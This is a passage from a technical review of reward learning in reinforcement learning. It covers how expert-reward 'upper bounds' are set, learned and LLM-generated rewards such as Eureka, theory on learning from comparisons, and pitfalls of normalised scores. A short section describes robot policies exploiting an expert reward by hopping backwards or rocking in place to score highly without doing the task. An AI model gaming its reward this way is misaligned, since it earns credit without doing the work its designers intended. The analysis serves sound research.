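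Shaping also affects a scripted teacher's answers. If we ignore discounting, a potential changes a clip's total reward by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. Suppose the window stays shut in two clips, but the hand moves to the handle in only one of them. The teacher calls a tie under the sparse reward but prefers the clip with the hand movement under the shaped reward. Two expert rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore give the network different preferences to learn from.

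### Two reference policies in RL-VLM-F

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted two reference policies per algorithm in *RL-VLM-F*, while most papers plot only one. Their method replaces the human teacher with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They gave the model two images of the scene and a one-line goal, such as "to open the drawer", and asked which image was closer to the goal. They used Gemini-Pro and, for folding cloth, GPT-4V, both long superseded. The rest of the method follows PEBBLE, with SAC training the policy on the learned reward.

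Wang and colleagues trained two reference policies with SAC, one on the benchmark's own hand-written reward and the other on a sparse reward of 1 when the robot had achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. They ran seven tasks. One was balancing a pole on a cart. Three came from Meta-World and involved opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three came from SoftGym, a suite of simulated soft materials, and involved folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water.

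Which of the two references is better justified as an upper bound depends on the task, because the plotted score does. On the three Meta-World tasks, the score is the success rate. The sparse reward is given only for success, so, discounting aside, its optimal policy is the true upper bound. As with PEBBLE, the hand-written reward gives no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that for the cube task it includes a reward for grasping, which isn't needed to push a cube into a hole. On the other four tasks, the score is the return under the benchmark's reward, so the upper bound is the policy optimal for that reward, and the sparse reward offers no guarantee.

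Tasks also differ in how likely the robot is to succeed by accident, which affects how well the sparse reference does. In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object, which shortens the run of correct moves the robot has to make by chance. In the cloth task, the simulator has already grasped the corner, and the robot only chooses where to put it down, in two dimensions. To straighten the rope, the robot has to coordinate both ends, choosing six numbers at each step. A sparse reward would probably do worst where success takes the longest unbroken run of good choices, regardless of the dense reference's score.

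Wang and colleagues present the results as learning curves and conclude only that their method's final performance can match the ground-truth reward on most tasks. This leaves open how close either reference came to the best possible policy.

They also compared their method with a scripted teacher that uses the benchmark's reward, which they call an upper bound "in theory". The scripted teacher is really a third reference, because its policy also trains on a learned reward. Their method outperformed it on the cube task.

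### How accurate a learned reward has to be

When a learned reward is accurate everywhere, a short proof shows how close a policy trained on it is guaranteed to come to the true bound.

Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ differs from the expert reward $r$ by at most $e$ at every state and action. Follow any one policy and score it with both rewards. The two scores differ by at most $e$ at the first step, $\gamma e$ at the second, $\gamma^2 e$ at the third and so on, which adds up to

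$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal policy for the learned reward. Then

$$V_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; V_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; V_r(\pi^*) - \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The first step scores $\hat\pi$ with the learned reward instead of the expert reward, which changes its score by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second holds because no policy, including $\pi^*$, scores higher than $\hat\pi$ on the learned reward. The third switches back to the expert reward to score $\pi^*$, which again changes the score by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Under the expert reward, $\hat\pi$ therefore scores at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimal policy.

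With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. An error of $e = 0.05$ gives a loss of up to $2 \times 0.05 / 0.01 = 10$, a tenth of that maximum. A loss this large can occur if one behaviour earns 0.55 per step under the expert reward, another earns 0.45, and the network predicts 0.50 for both. Each prediction is off by 0.05. Because the predicted rewards are equal, training may produce either behaviour, and the worse one earns 0.10 less at every step, or 10 less in all.

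The guarantee is relative to the optimal policy, not the reference policy. If the optimal return is 95 and the reference policy reaches only 80, a policy optimal for this learned reward is certain to score at least 85, which is above the ceiling. But training may not find that policy. An algorithm that fell 15 short on the expert reward may fall just as short on the learned one, and any such shortfall adds to the 10 points the guarantee already allows.

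A network trained on comparisons rarely meets the condition, mainly because the condition must hold for every state and action. Even 1,400 queries about pairs of fifty-step clips cover at most 140,000 steps. Gymnasium's walker has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. If each could only be high or low, there would still be $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, combinations. The walker can't physically reach many of these, but the network also has to be right about states and actions that no clip has shown.

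A low average error does not guarantee a good policy. A network could match the expert reward in 999 states out of 1,000 and be wrong by 1 in the last, for an average error of 0.001. If the robot can stay in that state, earning 1 per step from the network and 0 from the expert reward, the policy can end up with no expert reward at all. Training makes this more likely than chance would, because it moves the policy towards whatever the network rates highly, including states it rates highly by mistake. Some learned rewards that predict preferences well fail in this way when a policy is optimised against them.

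Errors can also cancel out within a clip, since comparisons depend only on the clip's total reward. The condition also requires the scale to match, but comparisons can leave a network's outputs ten times too large. This scale error does no harm. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a good policy, so a learned reward may violate it badly and still have the right optimal policy.

### Whether comparisons are harder to learn from

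The guarantee assumes an accurate reward and does not cover how many queries it would take to get one. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) study that problem in theory in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* They find that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the feedback here consists of comparisons, may not be more difficult than standard RL under some fairly strong assumptions.

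They put an interface between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of every reward function that still fits the answers so far. When the algorithm asks for the reward of some behaviour, it works as follows:

1. If all the functions on the list roughly agree about the behaviour, relative to one fixed baseline, the interface returns their value and asks nothing.
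2. If they disagree, the teacher compares the behaviour with the baseline many times over.
3. The interface turns the share of answers favouring the behaviour into a number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 73% means a reward about 1 higher than the baseline's.
4. It then drops the functions that don't fit this number.

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that, with high probability, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with exactly as much practice in the environment as it would need with the true reward. The extra cost is the queries. Their number, up to logarithmic factors, is

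$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g^2}$$

where $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, $g$ is the size of reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is explained below. The amount of practice doesn't appear in the formula, so a robot that needs ten times as many steps doesn't for that reason need ten times as many answers. To work out $g$ for small tasks with a finite list of states, they use the same argument as above for episodes of $H$ steps, where the loss is at most $2He$.

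This result is stronger than matching a reference policy because it concerns the optimal policy. Comparisons needn't leave a permanent gap below the true bound, but this depends on three assumptions. The true reward must be among the functions the interface starts with. The *link function*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, must be known. It must also have a slope of at least $\alpha > 0$ over the range of possible differences, so that a larger difference always shows up as a higher share of answers.

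The last assumption excludes the most common scripted teacher, which always picks the higher total. Wang, Liu and Jin give an example with three final states, where the teacher always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. One action leads to the first or third state with equal chance, and the other always leads to the second. If the states are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, the first action is worth 0.25 on average and is better than the second action, which is worth 0. If the states are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, the first action is worth −0.25 on average and is worse. Both sets of values fit every answer the teacher gives, so no number of queries can determine which action is optimal.

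A teacher who makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does, because mistakes are more frequent when two options are close, so their frequency indicates how close the options are. Measuring that frequency requires asking the same question repeatedly. The methods in B-Pref didn't do this, and inconsistent answers only hurt them. Also, in most robot simulators an action has a fixed result, so gambles like this one are less of a problem.

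With human teachers, the second assumption is the doubtful one, because nobody knows a person's link function. Wang, Liu and Jin show that even when the link function is known to be one of two candidates, knowing every preference probability exactly is not always enough to determine the optimal policy.

The slope $\alpha$ is also a practical difficulty because, as the paper acknowledges, it can shrink exponentially with the length of the behaviour under the Bradley–Terry model. If two clips differ by 10 in total reward, the teacher picks the worse one about once in 22,000 answers, and distinguishing a difference of 10 from one of 12 would take tens of thousands of repeats. With $\alpha$ set by a difference of 10, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ alone is nearly 500 million. Wang, Liu and Jin conjecture that a less pessimistic measure of the slope would be enough, which seems plausible because an algorithm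 seldom needs an exact estimate of how bad a terrible clip is.

Later theory has widened the result and found limits to it. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm can learn efficiently from comparisons of whole episodes without the earlier restrictions on the form of the reward. Their proof instead requires a single fixed distribution of states and actions that covers reasonably well everything the candidate policies might visit, and some conditions on the functions used for estimation.

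They also built a family of two-step tasks in which the number of episodes needed grows roughly with the square of $d$, here the number of parameters in the reward, if a reward follows each step, but exponentially in $d$ if only the total is given at the end. The proof covers totals, not comparisons, but Chen and colleagues regard comparisons as weaker feedback, so comparisons of whole episodes presumably do no better on these tasks. A reference policy that gets the expert reward at every step would have a very large advantage there.

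Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses its reward estimate and its estimates of future return together. They show that fitting the reward first and then planning with it can fail, because a wrong reward can send the learner to states where it gathers no data that would correct the error. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough. PEBBLE and its successors also fit the reward first, though they repeat the cycle with fresh queries. PEBBLE's results on the walker and the cheetah suggest that the worst case is rare on benchmark tasks, but the theoretical guarantees for learning from comparisons don't automatically cover the methods whose learning curves are compared with the expert-reward ceiling.

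## Learned rewards that score above the expert reward

A policy trained on a learned reward can score higher than the reference policy, which is trained on the expert reward, because the reference policy may not be optimal. Unless the difference is due to chance, a higher score means that training on the expert reward didn't maximize it. It doesn't mean that the learned reward describes the task better, because both policies are scored with the expert reward.

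Researchers usually attribute such results to shaping, meaning that the learned reward makes good behaviour easier to find. Another possibility is that the run on the expert reward had too few steps, unsuitable settings or too little exploration. Both explanations often apply, since shaping helps most where training without it struggles. Comparing the best of many learned rewards with a single expert reward also favours the learned reward. Some leads are due to chance. If runs of each method vary with a standard deviation of 100 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 63, so a lead of 50 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

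### Eight simulated robots in 2017

Christiano and colleagues exceeded the upper bound, although they aimed only to do nearly as well as a policy trained on the expert reward. They used eight tasks: a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a cheetah, a four-legged "ant", an arm reaching for a dot, and two carts balancing a single and a double pendulum. On each task, they compared a policy trained with 700 queries to a person against policies trained with 350, 700 and 1,400 queries to a scripted teacher, and against a reference policy. They trained all the policies with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change a policy.

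Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the expert rewards beforehand. They removed the standard penalty for large torques because a person watching a clip can't see them. They also stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell, because an early ending reveals something about the task without any query, and added a penalty to the reward instead.

With 700 answers, the learned-reward policies nearly matched the reference policy on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better than the reference. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones, depending on the task. However, each human curve shows a single training run, while every other curve averages five. One of the researchers answered the queries for the cheetah and the reaching arm, and contractors answered the rest.

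Christiano and colleagues suggest that the policies with 1,400 answers did better "perhaps because the learned reward function is slightly better shaped". In their account, the network gives positive rewards to any behaviour that typically comes before high reward. Suppose a hopper earns reward only in the air and always crouches before it jumps. Nearly every clip with a good jump also contains a crouch, so the network can fit the answers by assigning part of the reward to the crouch. A policy that has learned to crouch but not yet to jump then earns some reward. The same error could also reward a hopper that crouches and stays down, and new queries would be needed to correct it.

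The paper offers this only as a conjecture and doesn't test it directly, and one of its other experiments fits the idea poorly. Christiano and colleagues fitted a network to the exact total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons, and it worked much worse on the robot tasks. That network could also spread credit from a jump to a crouch, so spreading credit can't by itself explain the higher scores. They attribute the network's worse results to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes totals hard to predict but matters less for comparisons.

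Christiano and colleagues also describe adding a bonus for varied actions when a policy trained on the learned reward, to keep it exploring while the reward changed, but they mention no such bonus for the reference policies. The extra exploration alone might give policies trained on the learned reward a slight lead, and so might chance, with only five runs per curve.

The most striking result came from the ant, where human answers clearly outperformed scripted ones with 700 queries each, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer an ant that was standing upright. If neither ant was upright, they were to choose the one whose centre was higher, and speed to the right only broke ties. For the hopper and the walker, movement to the right came first and height broke ties.

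The contractors were therefore applying a rule that the researchers had written for them. The ant's expert reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues report that this simple bonus was less useful than the human answers. This is some evidence that a robot can learn a good shaping rule from people's comparisons, but little evidence that people supply such rules from their own judgement. A test with a scripted teacher programmed with the same priorities would have shown how much the people contributed. The result also comes from a single run, so it could be due to chance.

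The same paper has a clearer case of shaping in *Enduro*, a racing video game. The learner rarely passes another car by accident, so it can learn little from the game's score. Human teachers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the score with the algorithm A3C. But its results were comparable to those of DQN, another algorithm that trains on the score, so human shaping helped because A3C was a weak reference for that game.

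### The best reward for a limited learner

Shaping has a more general theory behind it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the measure that judges it, which they called fitness. Given a learning agent, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards and a range of environments, the optimal reward is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

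where $h_r$ is everything that happens to the agent while it learns from reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The fitness function is usually one of the candidates for $r$, but nothing in the definition makes it the winner. Finding the winner is the optimal reward problem, the subject of Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with an agent on a 6-by-6 grid that has food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each step it isn't hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. It can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Drinking adds no fitness.

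Researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards produced more fitness than any reward that ignored thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. That small difference helps because the agent learns to drink without first discovering that drinking makes eating possible. Larger differences did worse because they made quenching thirst too rewarding.

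The learning algorithm in this experiment would eventually find the optimal policy, but that can take longer than the agent's lifetime. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) made the agent's limits explicit and varied them. In one experiment, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, every move looked equally good. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the agent hadn't taken recently in its current position, which made it search systematically.

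The added reward made no difference to an agent that couldn't plan, which moved randomly whatever the reward, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm. It helped agents between these extremes a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern holds generally, and that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's.

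In another version, the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it was right on top of it. Trained on the designer's reward, which counts worms eaten, it averaged 0.0000086 worms per step, far below the 0.0060 of an agent moving at random. With the best reward found, it averaged 0.0745. Dividing this by the average under the designer's reward gives a normalised return of more than 8,600, but the agent still ate only about 65% as many worms as one that kept track of where the worm might be, which averaged 0.1153.

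A test closer to robotics used a two-link arm that had to swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward was −1 per step until the arm succeeded. A reward of roughly $-0.1 + h$, where $h$ is the height of the tip, led to faster learning at every setting except the coarsest.

Luck does not plausibly explain these results. In the planning experiment, for instance, Sorg and colleagues chose each reward by its performance over 10,000 steps, then measured it again over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. The experiments show that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the reward used to evaluate it, and every algorithm that trains robots is limited.

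These results don't establish that a network fitted to preferences will be such a reward. Sorg and colleagues searched for theirs, using the designer's score to decide which rewards to keep. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this kind of result "weak mitigation" because it concerns the existence of helpful rewards. A preference-learning method fits its network to the teacher's answers and doesn't check whether the fitted reward is easy to train on.

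### Eureka's generated rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model carry out the search. Eureka's main method does not learn from preferences. Nobody compares clips, and there is no reward network. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced, writes reward functions as computer code:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the robot can observe. It writes 16 reward functions.
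2. PPO trains one policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. The software scores each policy with a task metric, such as whether a drawer is open.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with figures on how its components and the task metric changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

The search runs five times from scratch, with five rounds in each run, and produces up to 400 candidates per task. A variant of Eureka replaces the automatic metrics with a person's written comments. ICPL, a later method, uses a similar loop but has people choose between the policies.

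Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a fast robot simulator, and on the 20 tasks of the Dexterity benchmark, in which a pair of simulated hands passes objects, opens doors and so on. They compared it with the benchmarks' expert rewards, which they call "Human", and with training directly on the task metric, which they call "Sparse". For Dexterity they report success rates. The Isaac metrics have different units, so there they use a human-normalised score:

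$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{\lvert \text{Human} - \text{Sparse} \rvert}$$

All three terms are values of the task metric. If training on the metric (Sparse) gives a running speed of 1, the expert reward gives 5 and a generated reward gives 7, the score is $6/4 = 1.5$. Usually, a score of 0 means the generated reward matches Sparse and 1 means it matches the expert reward. But if the expert reward does worse than Sparse, the expert reward scores −1 because the denominator is an absolute value. The score also becomes very large when the results for Sparse and the expert reward are close. If the expert reward in this example gave a speed of 1.2, the same generated reward would score 30.

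B-Pref's normalised return has no such second reference point. The usual argument for an upper bound applies only loosely to these experiments, because the "Human" policy trains on a different function from the one that scores it. The policy that trains on the scoring function is Sparse, which is the zero point of the scale. Scoring above "Human" is therefore less surprising than scoring above the upper bound in a standard preference-learning experiment.

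Eureka matched or exceeded the expert reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%) overall. Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that Eureka "outperforms human experts" on these tasks, although some were ties. The average normalised improvement was 52%. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme values.

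One Dexterity task shows how easily a policy can outperform an expert reward that is poorly suited to training. Two hands have to hold a kettle and a bucket and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. Policies trained on the expert reward succeeded 11% of the time, and those trained on a version revised by Eureka succeeded 91% of the time. The expert formula rewards moving the spout toward the bucket only when the distances from each hand's five fingertips to its handle add up to less than 0.7. In the training log that Ma and colleagues print, the bucket hand's total mostly stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, so the robot seldom received the reward for moving the spout. The gain of 80 percentage points therefore reflects the weakness of the expert formula more than the ability of GPT-4.

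*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) attributes this kind of problem to the limits of the reward's designer, whereas Singh and colleagues had a limited agent in mind. It interprets the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants.

Ma and colleagues also calculated the generated and expert rewards at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. Most generated rewards that outperformed expert ones correlated only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively. Correlations were lower on harder tasks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to expert rewards being further from optimal there.

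Two rewards can be weakly correlated and still be for the same task. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change the reward at every step without changing the optimal policy. Differences in scale within a reward can also affect the correlation. One of the negatively correlated rewards for opening a drawer includes the term $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 at $x = 0.1$ and about 2,400 at the threshold for success, while the two terms for reaching the handle never exceed 1. The correlation over a whole run therefore depends heavily on the steps where the drawer is nearly open. Although this reward and the expert reward are for opening the same drawer, their correlation was −0.30. The policy trained on this reward had a human-normalised score of 11.98.

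### Four hundred candidates against one

Eureka's comparison with expert rewards is uneven because its search picks the best of many candidates. If 400 candidates were independent draws from a bell curve, the best would lie about three standard deviations above the average. The best candidate could therefore beat the expert reward even if a typical one were much worse. The results fit this pattern, since the best rewards of the first round did worse than the expert rewards and Eureka overtook them only in later rounds.

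Part of the gain from selection is real, since a reward that wins because PPO learns well from it is a better reward for PPO. The gain also doesn't come only from luck, since two rounds of 16 candidates, with feedback in between, did better than 32 first attempts. Ma and colleagues further reduced the effect of luck by training five policies on the final reward, compared with one for each candidate during the search.

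Eureka was at a disadvantage in the PPO settings, which came from the benchmarks and had been tuned by their designers to work with the expert rewards. But Ma and colleagues took the best of ten checkpoints from each training run. They did this for every method, but it favours methods whose performance fluctuates more, and on Dexterity the learning curves for Eureka's rewards were less smooth than those for expert rewards. Their headline results also use the best of the five restarts.

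The benchmark designers presumably also revised their rewards by trial and error. But the comparison uses only their final versions and doesn't control for how many attempts they made, or whether they judged those attempts by the metric that Eureka optimised.

Later work confirms that generated rewards vary widely in quality. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average generated reward fails and that finding a good one takes many runs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, gives an example from one round of Eureka on Meta-World's button-pressing task, in which the best of eight generated rewards led to 89% success and the worst to none.

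### Results from 2025 and 2026

Generated rewards have continued to outperform expert ones in recent work. *Text2Touch* (2025) used them to train a robot hand to turn objects by touch. Five language models with four styles of prompt wrote 2,000 reward functions, and the best from each model was used for full training. These consistently outperformed the expert reward with about a tenth of the variables and a quarter of the lines of code, and they again correlated weakly with it. The policies also transferred from simulation to a physical hand. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the simulator explains their advantage, but it doesn't remove the effect of choosing from 2,000 candidates.

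*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes generated rewards as typically far better than human-written ones, but its main experiments compare methods of generating rewards with one another, giving each the same budget for training policies. One method never saw the benchmark's score and chose among candidates by having a vision-language model rate how completely they did the task. It ranked above all but one of the published methods that did use the score. A method can therefore be competitive without selecting on the benchmark's score, though this one also chose from many candidates.

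The same paper shows that a high score can come from exploiting the expert reward. On a humanoid robot benchmark, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the expert reward, and both people who rated them judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote programs by hand that earned a similar amount by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A policy that exceeds the upper bound in this way earns more of the expert reward without doing the task better.

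Some papers still treat the expert reward as an upper bound. *RDA* (2026), which generates rewards for robot arms and humanoids, calls the benchmarks' dense rewards the upper bound and their sparse success signals the lower bound. But it limits this claim to what is possible without a language model writing the reward, so its own method can score higher without contradicting it.

Generated rewards can also make learning harder. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) includes rewards that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for an ant and a humanoid, on which training failed. In the ant's reward, the main term is twice the forward speed multiplied by two scores, one for heading and one for uprightness. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a clumsy ant that moves at 0.5 m/s and scores 0.5 on each receives 0.25 from this term. An ant standing still in a perfect posture receives 1.7 from separate bonuses for posture,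 heading and height. The clumsy ant receives about 1.3 in total, even at full height and before any penalties for bouncing or drifting sideways, so its first attempts at walking lower its reward.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* suggests that such multiplied terms and heavy penalties may weaken the signal a robot needs to explore. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Control Suite's walker also multiplies posture by speed and trains well, though it gets little reward for standing still. An emphasis on standing upright seemed to help an ant learn to walk in 2017 but apparently hindered learning here, so whether shaping helps depends on the numerical values in the reward as well as the behavior it encourages.

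Recent evidence is thinner for rewards learned from preferences. The small leads over the reference policies that Bai and colleagues reported in the large mazes could easily be due to chance. *MAPL* (2026) builds helpful shaping into its method, whereas Christiano and colleagues' method left it to accident. A language model compares recordings of a legged robot on several criteria, and the software turns the resulting scores into a reward based on differences in potential.

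### Which explanations remain

The four explanations fare differently across the main results:

| Result | Shaping | Weak reference | Selection | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 1,400 scripted queries | Possible but untested | Possible, given the exploration bonus | No sign of it | Possible: small lead, five runs |
| Christiano and colleagues, ant with human queries | Likely, through the written instructions | Possible | No sign of it | Possible: one human run |
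| Sorg and colleagues, limited agents | Demonstrated | Yes, by design | Used to find the reward | Very unlikely |
| Ma and colleagues, Eureka | Likely | Likely on tasks such as the kettle | Substantial | Unlikely across 29 tasks |
| *Text2Touch* | Plausible | Unclear | Substantial | Unclear |

Fairly inexpensive experiments could rule out some of the explanations in the table. To test for shaping, researchers could freeze a learned reward after training, then train new policies on it and on the expert reward with identical settings and many random seeds. If the policies trained on the learned reward still score higher, researchers could give the reference policy more training steps or a different algorithm and see whether its score catches up. Eureka needs another control, an expert reward whose author has also had 400 attempts scored by the task metric.

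## What a percentage of the ceiling means

Researchers often report the result of an experiment on learned rewards as a percentage of the ceiling. If a policy reaches 88% of the reference policy's score, most readers will take it to be nearly as good. They are relying on premise 2, that the score measures how close a policy comes to the reference policy. But the percentage also depends on choices unrelated to the robot's behaviour, such as at what point in training researchers measure the score and which behaviour scores zero under the expert reward.

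### Four ways to compute the figure

Suppose researchers pause training five times to test both policies, and record these returns:

| Training steps | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-reward policy | 300 | 600 | 850 | 700 | 720 |
| Reference policy | 200 | 500 | 800 | 900 | 900 |

The simplest figure is the ratio of the final returns, 720/900, or 80%. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues use a ratio like this after training has converged. It describes the policies a user would get, but not how quickly they were learned. It also doesn't show that the learned-reward policy was better 200,000 steps earlier.

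Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, cite B-Pref for their normalised return but compute something different. They divide the two returns at each point in training and average the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{return of the learned-reward policy at time } t}{\text{return of the reference policy at time } t}$$

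In the example, the ratios are 1.50, 1.20, 1.06, 0.78 and 0.80, which average 1.07. By this measure, the learned-reward policy seems to beat the ceiling by 7%, although it finishes 20% below it. The first ratio is large because the reference policy was still earning very little, and the average gives it the same weight as the last. A fast start can therefore raise the average enough to obscure a weaker finish. Dividing the learned-reward policy's average return by the reference policy's makes small early returns matter less, and gives 96% here.

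A third option is to compare the best score each policy reached at any point, 850/900, or 94%. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure for a drone. The argument for it is that engineers can save a copy of the policy at each test, called a checkpoint, and keep the best one. However, as in the Eureka experiments, taking the best checkpoint favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose two policies both have a true return of 800, but their test scores have standard deviations of 50 and 10. The best of 20 tests averages about 893 for the first policy and 819 for the second, so the first would appear to reach 109% of the second's performance even though they are equally good.

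Published comparisons can mislead by mixing final scores with scores based on a maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined algorithms for 26 Atari video games, some of which had been evaluated in the first way and some in the second. Changing the evaluation protocol made more difference than changing the algorithm. One algorithm had seemed better than another only because it had been evaluated with the more generous protocol.

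Picking a checkpoint by its return also requires the expert reward. A team that uses human preferences because it has no expert reward can't do this, so someone has to choose the checkpoint by eye.

The success rates that researchers report for robot arms have a natural zero, which is a robot that never completes the task, and changing the reward formula can't move it. But a success rate records only whether the robot passed the threshold for success, so an arm that leaves a drawer one centimetre short of the threshold gets the same score as one that never touches the handle. Dividing one success rate by another can also make a poor result look good. If the policy trained on the expert-designed reward succeeds 50% of the time, a policy that succeeds 45% of the time reaches 90% of the ceiling, although both fail at least half the time.

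### Where the reward has its zero

Returns have no natural zero. Suppose the two policies earn 600 and 900 over episodes of 1,000 steps, so the first reaches 67% of the ceiling. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes neither the task nor the policies' behaviour, because all episodes have the same length. The returns become 1,600 and 1,900, however, and the first policy reaches 84%. Subtracting 0.5 from every step instead gives 100 and 400, or 25%.

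With a constant $c$ added at each of $H$ steps, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{R_{\text{learned}} + cH}{R_{\text{reference}} + cH}$$

which gets closer to 1 as $c$ grows. Adding 29.1 per step would bring the same policy to 99% of the ceiling. If both returns are negative, the ratio even reverses the ranking, since a policy that earns −1,200 reaches 133% of a ceiling of −900. Multiplying the reward by a positive number, on the other hand, leaves the ratio unchanged.

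A percentage of the ceiling depends partly on constants in the reward that engineers chose for other reasons. Gymnasium's walker, for example, gets a bonus for staying upright, so standing still scores 25% of a ceiling set by a policy that runs at 3 m/s, instead of the 0% it would score without the bonus.

The repair is to subtract the return of a policy that chooses its actions at random:

$$\frac{R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

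If a random policy earns 100 in the first example, the figure is 500/800, or 62.5%. Adding 1 to every step also raises the random policy's return, to 1,100, so the figure stays at 62.5%. Researchers have long normalized Atari scores this way, with a random player scoring 0 and an average human 1, as Agarwal and colleagues explain.

A random policy is a low floor for a legged robot because random torques make it fall over, so a policy that has only learned to stand would get a good deal of credit. A policy trained on a trivial reward can be a much higher floor.

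The score used as the ceiling can also cause problems. Many papers on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, divide each score by PPO's score. Agarwal and colleagues found that averages of these ratios depended heavily on a few games, and recommended using estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores instead. For the Control Suite, they divided by 1,000, the highest score any policy can earn. A badly trained reference policy can't lower this ceiling, but a percentage of it no longer measures how much performance the learning method lost by using comparisons instead of the expert-designed reward.

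Even on a well-chosen scale, an average score doesn't show how a policy falls short. A walker that always moves a little too slowly could average 900, and so could one that walks perfectly in nine episodes out of ten but falls immediately in the tenth. The second is much worse when someone has to pick the robot up after a fall.

### How many training runs

Because results vary between random seeds, a reported score is usually an average over several runs. To test how misleading these averages can be, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of runs. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score across games reliably, whereas papers commonly used three to ten. They also re-examined published results on six Control Suite tasks and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had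 been reported to improve on.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which B-Pref also uses. Suppose eight runs score 100, 820, 850, 870, 890, 900, 910 and 940. The ordinary mean is 785, because the one failed run pulls it down. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle four scores, 877.5. With few runs, the interquartile mean is steadier than the mean when there are outliers. It is also steadier than the median, which can stay the same even if scores on nearly half the tasks are zero. But it doesn't show that one training run in eight failed, which matters to someone who can do only one run.

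An average should also be reported with a confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap. For each task, it randomly draws as many runs as there originally were, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the summary score from this sample, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. In their tests this worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three runs, which allow only ten different samples per task.

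A percentage of the ceiling needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both scores in the ratio. The reference policy's score, like the learned-reward policy's, is an average over a few runs, so dividing by it as if it were exact ignores its uncertainty.

### Percentages for different label budgets

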